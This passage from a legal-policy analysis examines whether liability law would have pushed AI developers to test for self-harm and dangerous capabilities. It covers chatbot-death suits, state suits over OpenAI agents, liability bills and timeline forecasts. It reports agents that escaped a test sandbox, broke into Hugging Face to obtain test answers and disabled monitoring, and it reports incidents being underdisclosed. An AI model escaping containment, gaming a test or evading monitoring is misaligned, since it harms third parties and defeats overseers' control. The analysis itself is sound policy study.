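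Weil believes courts have the power to adopt his punitive damages too, but he thinks legislation is more likely. Existing law requires malice or recklessness, and he knows of no precedent for awards based on harm that did not happen. Such awards might be unconstitutional even if a statute authorized them. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 900 times the damage.

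Only legislators could require developers to buy insurance or enact several penalties that Ramakrishnan suggests they consider. For example, a developer that injured someone would pay extra if it had not hired independent evaluators, and after a catastrophe its directors could be personally liable for that failure. These penalties would encourage testing more directly than ordinary negligence law does. But legislators would pass them because they already feared catastrophic AI, so the penalties cannot count as part of what would have happened without that fear.

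### What the two kinds of test measure

A self-harm test measures how a model behaves with a user at risk, while a dangerous capability evaluation measures what the model can do when a skilled person tries hard to make it succeed. Testers may turn off the model's safeguards, train it further or give it tools. For weapons, the broad question is whether the model would help someone more than books and search engines do. For cyberattacks, testers may have the model attack practice systems.

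| | Self-harm test | Weapons or cyberattack capability test |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How often the model responds badly to a user at risk | Whether the model can carry out a dangerous task or help someone else to |
| Version tested | Usually the one the public will get, with its safeguards | Often one without safeguards, sometimes with extra training or tools |
| Who judges the results | Clinicians, or software that follows their guidance | Weapons specialists, or software that checks whether an attack worked |
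| Who can run it | Anyone with an account, once the model is public | The developer, or outsiders with special access |
| Usual response to a bad result | Train the model to respond better | Add safeguards, restrict access, or withhold the model |

A model that refuses every dangerous request could get a perfect score for behavior and still be able to do what the requests describe. This matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because criminals can then easily undo the training that makes the model refuse.

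A plaintiff's expert, a journalist or an attorney general can check a developer's self-harm results by opening an account and repeating the conversations. If the developer skips the test, the results may soon appear in a complaint anyway. Few outsiders can test for dangerous capabilities, and those who can depend on the developers. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of AI companies founded many of the leading evaluation groups. He suspects that many still own shares in their old employers, and the groups need the companies' permission to examine their models. These experts may therefore be reluctant to testify for a victim. In the counterfactual, fewer such groups would exist, since concern about catastrophic AI led people to found them.

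### Would one kind have led to the other?

A company that already tests for self-harm has software that runs thousands of trials, staff who interpret the scores, and a point before release when it can stop the launch over a bad score. Adding a test for dangerous capabilities would therefore cost it less than starting from nothing. But it would still lack weapons specialists, secure places to work and, most importantly, a reason to run such a test.

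OpenAI's history suggests that testing for one kind of danger does not lead naturally to testing for another. OpenAI was already testing GPT-4o for hacking and autonomous replication in 2024, but took more than a year to add emotional reliance, a danger it had already noticed, to its standard tests. A company that tested only for self-harm would be unlikely to start testing for biological weapons capabilities unprompted, just as car makers prepared mainly for the crash tests they knew.

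There is no good example on record of a developer that tested first for harm to users and later for catastrophic risks. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for both. Ramakrishnan notes that most published evaluations have concerned catastrophic risks, and that developers committed to significant testing for mental health and child safety only more recently.

Any large company would probably check whether its chatbot gives out instructions for making a bomb, because a journalist would try it. But this is another test of behavior. Once the chatbot refused reliably, the company would have little reason to test what the model could do without its safeguards.

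Cyberattacks differ from biological weapons because the dangerous ability is also a selling point. Developers compete to offer the best programming model, and a model that finds security flaws is valuable to the people who repair them. A developer would therefore measure part of this ability for commercial reasons, and its business customers might ask whether the model could break into their own systems. Cyberattacks, unlike biological weapons, also have early victims. People whose systems a model has attacked can sue while the developer is still solvent, as the 2026 incidents with escaped agents may show.

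The forecast gives a 54% chance that most leading developers would be testing for consumer harm within ten years of a chatbot's mass launch. If they were, there might be a 25% chance that commercial and legal pressure had also led them to test systematically for cyberattack capabilities, and a 10% chance for biological weapons. Both numbers are guesses, and the first is higher because hacking skill has commercial value. Assuming that developers that did not test for harm to users would not run either of these tests, the overall forecasts are about 14% for cyberattacks and 5% for biological weapons. They exclude the possibility that Congress would require the tests after a disaster, as it did for drugs after the elixir deaths.

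## What do the government suits over escaped AI agents show?

State officials have used ordinary consumer-protection and unfair-competition law against OpenAI over AI agents that escaped during testing and attacked another company. California sued less than four months after OpenAI announced the attack, although the main victim was not suing as a customer and had suffered little damage. This counts against the view that such law reaches only harm to users. But as of early December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on the merits of these claims, and the officials rely heavily on information and promises from earlier safety work.

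### The attack and the first demands

In July 2026, experimental agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left a restricted research setting and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's lawsuit, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to get the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI said it did not know it had lost control of them until Hugging Face reported the attack.

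The damage seems to have been small, though Hugging Face's accounts of it differ. According to a company statement, the agents accessed five customer datasets. The company's policy manager, Ian Reynolds, told a panel in August that the agents had read no datasets or user records.

On August 3, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 other Republican attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of evidence, including records of earlier break-ins by its models and any recommendations for stronger safeguards during tests. They warned that a court could penalize the company if it didn't preserve this evidence. They also demanded protection for whistleblowers and asked OpenAI to stop testing its models' advanced hacking skills until it could show that it could run such tests "in a controlled and responsible way".

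The letter could not force OpenAI to stop anything, but subpoenas soon followed. Alabama announced one on August 24 as part of an investigation under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served another on September 30, the day the FTC's investigation became public. By December the European Commission was planning formal investigations too, according to Reuters.

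### What Iowa and California allege

Iowa sued first, on October 14, in Polk County District Court. Its suit, like those seven other states filed that day, mostly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states also warn of agents committing computer crimes and cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face. Only Iowa brought a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, so a judge could uphold or dismiss that count independently of the claims about teenagers.

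Iowa's recent case against Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, gives some idea of how a court might treat the agent count. State AG Report's *Iowa, Oklahoma AGs Join Ongoing Wave of Roblox Scrutiny* describes a ruling that let the state pursue its deception claims and several unfairness claims under the Iowa Consumer Fraud Act. The judge dismissed other claims because of Section 230, but that law should be less of an obstacle here, since OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack. However, the children in the Roblox case used the company's product, whereas Hugging Face had not chosen to use the OpenAI models that attacked it.

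California's suit concerns only the agents. Bonta filed it on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. He relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, after leaving out or removing the safeguards it puts in its public models. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also allegedly broke its own policies and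 went ahead with experiments despite evidence that its security was too weak.

The deception claim is based on the contrast between these failures and OpenAI's public description of its testing as secure and closely monitored. The company later admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

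California wants court orders that would make OpenAI end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000 in penalties. They would each need 11,000 violations for the penalties to reach $55 million, the cost of the test in the earlier example. A court might count that many if it included every customer who saw a misleading statement about safety, so the deception claim may be worth far more than the claims about the escapes.

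OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since July. He pointed to detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. In August, OpenAI had said it was isolating its test environments better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Other developers' failures would not excuse OpenAI if its precautions were unreasonable, as with the tugs that had no radios.

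### Can consumer law reach an internal test?

Legal experts who spoke to MLex (2026) at the end of August, before either state sued, disagreed about whether these laws applied. Alan Raul, who lectures at Harvard Law School and leads the Future of Privacy Forum, called it a "stretch" to apply consumer law to a noncommercial test that did not directly affect consumers. He thought a creative lawyer could make the argument but a wise judge would reject it. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology was more hopeful, suggesting that a state could treat any difference between OpenAI's stated and actual safety practices as false advertising.

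Dong's approach avoids much of Raul's objection. A customer who chooses ChatGPT partly because OpenAI seems careful is a consumer, even if the careless act took place in a laboratory and hurt somebody else. California's deception claim relies on similar reasoning. But as with other deception claims, a developer could avoid it by promising less.

An unfairness claim does not need a broken promise, so it would do more to govern the testing itself. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, told MLex that consumer laws are most flexible when used by attorneys general, who can challenge broad practices without tying the case to one consumer. Alabama's law ends with a catch-all ban on unconscionable or deceptive practices "in the conduct of trade or commerce". Raul's objection is strongest here, because a court would have to decide whether an internal experiment counts as commerce. A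 state could answer that OpenAI ran the experiment to develop models it meant to sell.

The agents ran on experimental models in what was supposed to be an isolated setting, but the officials have sometimes described the experiment as if OpenAI had already put the model on the market. For example, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General, refers to a model that OpenAI "released". Because the model was not yet on the market, the incident is a poor fit for a law about products sold to the public. A ruling for the states would be significant for the same reason, since the law would then cover dangers that arise before a model has any users.

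Public nuisance fits the facts better, because it protects the public whether or not anyone bought anything. It can also support a claim against a company that no longer controls its product. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to remove lead paint hazards from old homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted the paint for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. But the case had begun 17 years earlier, and other states' courts have been less willing to extend nuisance law. Oklahoma's supreme court, for example, threw out a large nuisance judgment over opioids in 2021.

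Raul agreed with Dong that states might try a nuisance claim, but doubted that Hugging Face was the best test case, because the obvious damage was mainly the time the company spent on investigation and repairs. But Bonta argues that the danger extends well beyond one company. He alleges that OpenAI's agents have also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of sensitive health information, and that anything connected to the internet could be at risk. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", a much larger danger than those in the chatbot death suits.

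California is therefore treating the attack somewhat as Weil wanted courts to treat near misses, by acting on a small accident because the same danger could cause a much larger one. It is asking for changes to OpenAI's practices instead of punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen, so it does not need the new legal rule he proposed. A private plaintiff would have found this much harder. Hugging Face could sue for the cost of its investigation, but that would be a tiny sum to OpenAI, and the economic loss rule might bar the claim.

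AI-specific law did not clearly cover the incident. MLex reported in August that California was the only state whose AI transparency law had taken effect, and that its reporting rules did not clearly apply to incidents that were neither deadly nor seriously damaging. Wilf-Townsend thought it sensible for states to investigate under more flexible laws, but wrong to conclude that they did not need newer ones. He would also prefer authorities to learn about a developer's practices before a serious incident. These suits cannot achieve that for the attack on Hugging Face, which has already happened.

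### Safer tests or fewer tests?

OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of their cyberattack capabilities, the kind of dangerous-capability evaluation that the law would ideally encourage. Making the company pay for the escape gives it a reason to contain its agents better, but also makes testing more expensive.

Let *V* be what a test saves the company in expected liability, *B* the test's cost, *e* the chance that an agent escapes during it, and *F* what an escape would cost the company. The test's net value to the company is

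*N* = *V* − *B* − *e* × *F*

Suppose the test costs $55 million and would prevent an expected $100 million of harm, all of which the company would otherwise have to pay for. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of an escape, which would cause $1 billion of harm that the company would have to pay for. *N* is then −$5 million, so the company won't run the test in that form. If spending $10 million on better containment would reduce the chance of an escape to 0.5%, *N* becomes $30 million and the company runs the safer test, as liability should lead it to do.

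Now suppose the company expects to pay for only 60% of the harm that the test would prevent, perhaps because victims of a later cyberattack would struggle to prove which model the attacker used. *V* falls to $60 million. Even with the better containment, *N* is −$10 million, so the company skips a test that would be worth $30 million to society. If the company were not liable for escapes, it would run the unsafe version of the test, because $60 million exceeds the $55 million cost.

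The problem in this example is that the company pays in full for accidents during tests but only in part for accidents that tests would have prevented. The real law may well have the same imbalance. After Hugging Face reported the attack, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. But if a developer skips its tests and someone uses its model to commit a crime a year later, nobody may ever connect the crime to the developer.

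The 15 attorneys general added to this imbalance by asking OpenAI to stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show they were safe. That was a reasonable response to agents attacking strangers. But the letter did not ask OpenAI to hold back new models until it had finished the tests, so a company could comply by learning less about what its models can do. Bonta criticized OpenAI for removing safeguards during experiments, but capability tests often have to run without safeguards. If a court made developers keep them all on, the tests would be safer but much less informative.

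However, a developer that cancelled these tests would still risk an escape. California's complaint also covers training, which every developer has to do, and agents could escape while doing ordinary work inside the company. A developer that must contain its agents anyway can use much of the same equipment and monitoring for its tests, so testing safely may add little cost. It would also need to know how good its agents are at hacking to judge whether its containment was strong enough. Liability for escapes could therefore lead even a company with no interest in catastrophic risks to do some capability testing.

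### What the suits owe to earlier safety work

Much of the evidence against OpenAI came from its own statements. The 15 attorneys general quoted the company's post about the incident several times and used its wording to define the tests they wanted stopped. According to Boone, Bonta cites an October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and a November report that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Bonta also argues that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack because it had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A developer without a safety program would have published fewer such warnings, and might have known less about its own models.

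When Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company also signed a binding agreement with him that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He had leverage because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, a structure its founders chose partly because they were concerned about the dangers of advanced AI. An ordinary company would probably not have made him these promises.

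Part of the case would stand without any of this. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and reported it to the FBI, so the authorities would have known about it and might eventually have traced it to OpenAI, though probably more slowly than OpenAI identified its own agents. Breaking into another company's systems would also look wrongful even if OpenAI had no safety policy. But Bonta would have found it harder to show that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, and knowledge was central to the lead paint case.

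It is less certain that the attack would have happened, because without concern about catastrophic misuse, OpenAI might not have tested its agents' hacking skills so aggressively. But developers also have commercial reasons to build and measure those skills, so similar escapes would probably have happened eventually.

The suits may also make developers less open. OpenAI's disclosures gave the states material for their claims. The gap between the 27 incidents it disclosed and the more than 80 it admitted also helped Bonta accuse it of concealment. A developer reading the complaint could conclude that it should disclose everything, or that it should record and publish as little as possible. Recording and publishing little is dangerous if investigators find out, but it may appeal to a company that has had no public incident.

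The suits justify a small increase in the forecast for cyberattack testing. The previous estimate was a 25% chance that developers already testing for consumer harm would also test systematically for cyberattack capabilities. If the states' quick response is 1.3 times as likely when the law would eventually lead to such tests as when it would not, that chance rises to about 30%, and the overall forecast rises from about 14% to 16%. A ruling that unfair-competition law covers internal tests would justify a larger increase. The forecast for biological weapons stays at 5%, because a biological attack is unlikely to begin with an agent breaking into a company that can notice and report it.

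## How much later would testing driven by law have come?

The law alone would probably not have made most leading developers test for harm to users until about 2031, eight years after OpenAI first published results of such tests. It would probably have taken decades to make them test for dangerous capabilities, if it ever did. Estimates based only on the dates of the actual lawsuits would probably be too early, because plaintiffs have relied on promises and test results that developers might never have published without concerns about AI safety.

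### The lawsuits and the voluntary tests on one timeline

OpenAI reported both kinds of test in GPT-4's system card in March 2023, so the table counts from there. The last column counts from September 2023, when Anthropic published its standing commitment to test.

| Milestone | Date | Months after GPT-4's system card | Months after Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies | October 2024 | 19 | 13 |
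| Judge Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | May 2025 | 26 | 20 |
| Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | August 2025 | 29 | 23 |
| OpenAI adds psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to its baseline tests | October 2025 | 31 | 25 |
| 42 attorneys general ask companies to test before release | December 2025 | 33 | 27 |
| Florida sues OpenAI and makes testing part of its claims | June 2026 | 39 | 33 |
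| California sues OpenAI over escaped agents | November 2026 | 44 | 38 |
| A court orders a frontier developer to test before release | No known case by December 2026 | At least 45 | At least 39 |

The 31 months between GPT-4's system card and OpenAI's new mental health tests are closer to a minimum for the delay than to its likely length, because OpenAI was extending an existing program and the lawsuits were not the only pressure on it. OpenAI is also only one company, while the estimate concerns most of the leading developers.

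A death does not automatically lead to a lawsuit, either. A Belgian newspaper linked a man's suicide to a chatbot in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The first American wrongful-death suit over a chatbot came 19 months later.

### The week of tests before GPT-4o

Florida's allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of safety tests for GPT-4o into one week also appears in families' lawsuits. The Canadian mother who sued over her daughter's suicide alleges this in *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), as Adam Raine's parents did earlier. In the parents' amended complaint, their lawyers at Edelson PC attribute the claim to "reports".

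A Washington Post article of July 12, 2024, which the Sun Journal reprinted, cited three anonymous sources who said members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol before a May launch. The protocol came from the company's Preparedness Framework and covered catastrophic harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Testers finished the evaluations in one week despite complaints from employees. One source said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

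The article mentions neither months of planned tests nor Altman overruling staff who wanted more time, which the plaintiffs also allege. Those details may come from elsewhere. But GPT-4o clearly received more than that week of testing, because outside testers had been trying it since March, partly for self-harm. The article is therefore good evidence that OpenAI rushed its tests for catastrophic risks, but not that it rushed the tests that might have protected Adam.

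Florida's complaint has the same weakness. It cites an admission that the testing was "squeezed", which came from OpenAI's preparedness team, the team that evaluates catastrophic risks. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* quotes the admission.

A representative of the team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests. He said that the team had begun practice runs a few weeks before the launch and had evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. But the representative conceded that this was "just not the best way to do it". A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that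 the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favor because it made a bad result easier to act on. But it would have helped only if a week was enough to find the problem, and the advisers who reviewed the results had little time to analyze them.

### What plaintiffs took from voluntary testing

Without the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would have had no protocol to rush and no preparedness team to admit rushing it. Florida also alleges that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to controlling AI smarter than humans, but devoted only 1% to 2%. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) had already reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI never delivered the 20%. The allegation helps Florida portray OpenAI as putting revenue before safety, though the promise had little to do with teenagers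 who confide in a chatbot.

The Raines' lawyers make good use of OpenAI's published test results. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but only 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges, according to results OpenAI published in August 2025. Plaintiffs in older product cases often lost because they could not show what a missing test would have found. In this case, OpenAI ran the better test itself and published the results before the Raines sued.

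The states' cases over escaped agents have a similar background. Within days of OpenAI's announcement that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the models might have crossed one of the company's red lines. OpenAI's policy was supposed to make it pause development of models that did. Without the policy, the experts would have had to argue from scratch about what level of danger was unacceptable.

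Much of the plaintiffs' evidence would exist even without AI safety research. Garcia sued Character Technologies eight months after her son's death, although the company had no public testing program comparable to OpenAI's. The strongest evidence in *Raine* is Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' lawyers also compare how OpenAI handles suicide with how it handles copyright. ChatGPT refuses to provide song lyrics or the full text of a copyrighted book, so OpenAI evidently knew how to make it refuse. Copyright law alone gave the company enough reason to build that safeguard.

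Without voluntary testing, the first suits would probably have come at about the same time, but plaintiffs would have had a weaker case about what OpenAI knew and what a careful developer does.

### Standards from medicine, toys and software security

Plaintiffs could have borrowed standards from other fields to replace some of the missing ones. The lawyers in *Carrier* already borrow from medicine, saying that updates to GPT-4o let it act as a therapist "without a license" and that it posed as a medical professional. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from his office, Senator Josh Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car and asks why parents should be able to sue the toy's maker but not the AI's. Software security, with tests like Microsoft's, is another possible source of standards.

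Medicine would have been the most useful of these. Clinicians have established ways of responding to a suicidal patient, and an expert could judge a chatbot's answers against them, which is most of what a self-harm test requires. But a full clinical trial can take years, and OpenAI would argue that it never sold ChatGPT as a treatment.

Testing methods for toys and software security apply less well to chatbots. Toy laboratories check for known hazards such as lead and small parts, while security testers look for ways an intruder could get in. Neither method would have led a developer to check whether users become emotionally dependent after months of conversation. A plaintiff would have needed experts to adapt these methods to chatbots without a competitor's system card for comparison, and that work might have taken an extra year.

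Borrowing rules from other fields would have been much harder for dangerous capabilities. The biosafety rules that inspired Anthropic's safety levels were public, but a plaintiff would first have had to persuade a court that a language model resembles a dangerous organism, a comparison that came from people worried about catastrophic AI.

### Short, middle and long estimates

Each estimate below is the time from March 2023 until most leading developers would test before each major release, assuming no new statute intervenes.

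| Kind of test | Estimate | Assumption | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer harm | Short | Developers act once a judge lets a case like Garcia's proceed | 3 years |
| Consumer harm | Middle | Developers wait until states win a large settlement | 8 years |
| Consumer harm | Long | Appeals courts reject the claims and change their minds later | 16 years |
| Dangerous capabilities | Short | California's suit ends in a settlement that requires tests of hacking ability | 7.5 years |
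| Dangerous capabilities | Middle | The yearly chance of such testing stays at the level the earlier forecast implies | About 40 years |
| Dangerous capabilities | Long | Victims can never prove that a skipped test caused a disaster | Never |

The short estimate for consumer-harm testing is 36 months, which is the 26 months that passed before Conway's ruling plus ten more. OpenAI expanded its tests in less than ten months, but a company starting from nothing would need longer.

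The middle estimate is based on how long the social media litigation took. Thirty-three states sued Meta in October 2023, and the company settled 34 months later. At that pace, Florida's June 2026 suit would end in April 2029. Adding a year because the evidence is weaker and another for other developers to follow gives April 2031. This assumes that the states would insist on tests. If they accepted parental controls and time limits instead, as they mostly did with Meta, testing would come later.

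In the long estimate, appeals courts side with the developers in 2028, perhaps because they consider a chatbot's words protected speech. The court that rejected the claim of Roy Evans's widow against General Motors took 11 years to overrule itself, and a similar delay after 2028 would last until 2039.

The earlier forecast gives a rough check on the middle estimate. It put the chance of consumer-harm testing at 54% within ten years of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. If the chance is the same every year, call it *h*, then

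1 − (1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.54

which makes *h* about 7.5%. At that rate, the chance that testing has begun passes 50% after about nine years, in late 2031. The two methods agree closely, but they draw on much of the same evidence, so the agreement should not inspire much confidence.

For dangerous capability evaluations, the short estimate assumes that California's suit of November 2026 takes the same 34 months and that other developers take another year to follow, which gives a date of September 2030. This is optimistic because it assumes that OpenAI's agents would have escaped on the same date without voluntary testing, and that California would have had an equally good case. The estimate also covers only cyberattacks, and no comparable suit over biological weapons has begun.

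The middle estimate applies the formula to the 16% forecast for cyberattack testing, which gives a yearly chance of about 1.7% and even odds after about 40 years. For biological weapons testing, with a forecast of 5%, reaching even odds takes about 135 years. These figures are only illustrative, because both the AI industry and the law will change within 40 years. They do show that a 16% chance in ten years is far too low to expect that the tests would have come only a little late.

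### If a disaster had come early

An early disaster could have shortened all these delays. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, yet within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement, a senator had demanded information about the company's security, and OpenAI had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it worked on that security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). No lawsuit over a death is known to have delayed a frontier model so soon.

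A disaster that killed many people would have created far more pressure, but much of it would have fallen on Congress, as it did after the poisonous elixir of 1937. Congress might have required tests by statute long before the victims' cases reached a jury. This is the most likely way dangerous capability evaluations would have arrived well before the middle estimate, though they would have come too late to prevent the disaster that prompted them.

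### Bills to widen liability

Legislators could also have changed the pace by making developers easier or harder to sue. None of the bills and drafts described below is known to have become law by early December 2026.

The bill that would help families most directly is the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced on September 30, 2025. Garcia and Adam's father had testified before the Senate two weeks earlier. The bill would classify AI systems as products and, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn, among other grounds. If it passed, OpenAI could no longer defeat such claims by calling ChatGPT a service, which might bring the middle estimate for consumer-harm testing forward by a year or two. Since the bill responded to harm to children, senators might well have proposed it even without concerns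 about catastrophic AI.

In response to the escaped agents, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under both civil and criminal law (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill may add less to existing tort law than its sponsors suggest. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that state tort law and the FTC's powers could already apply to such attacks, but he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

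Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). That could matter most for dangerous capabilities, because the victims may never have used the model.

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. That position fits the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised to hire outside auditors but accepted no new regulator.

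### Bills to limit liability

Other bills would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield a developer that publishes its model's specifications from civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the model. PYMNTS quotes Lummis as saying this is not "blanket immunity", because professionals would remain responsible for their advice. But a developer would have less reason to test for bad medical advice if only the doctor could be sued.

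An Illinois bill of 2026, SB 3444, would protect a frontier developer from liability for mass casualties or at least $1 billion of property damage, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on its model. OpenAI supported the bill. It might lead developers to publish more about their tests, but it would also remove liability for ordinary negligence, which is the main legal reason to run a good test instead of a cheap one.

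A safe harbor for audited companies is meant to avoid this problem by requiring more of them in return. Ball, for example, proposes protecting developers from misuse suits only if they meet a heightened standard of care. His suggested safeguards include giving the government access to models before release so that it can test for national security risks. Attorneys general could still sue under consumer-protection law. SB 813, a California bill built on a similar idea, stalled in committee in 2025.

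### Could federal law block the suits?

Congress could preempt state law by passing a statute that overrides state rules on the same subject. Republicans and Democrats have both proposed this for AI, usually together with new federal duties.

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. It would impose a duty of care on developers and override some state AI rules, but might leave considerable room for general consumer-protection law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, large developers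 would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks and undergo outside audits, as Trahan's office explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

Senate leaders discussed a stronger version in September. According to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the federal government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests and had not published a text by mid-September.

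The effect on lawsuits depends on which state laws Congress overrides. Ball has drafted a statute that would set uniform national rules for developers but preserve general state law, including common law and consumer protection. Under that wording, Garcia, the Raines and Florida could all still have sued. If Congress also overrode general tort and consumer law, developers would face little risk of lawsuits from families or attorneys general, and pre-release testing would depend almost entirely on what the federal statute required.
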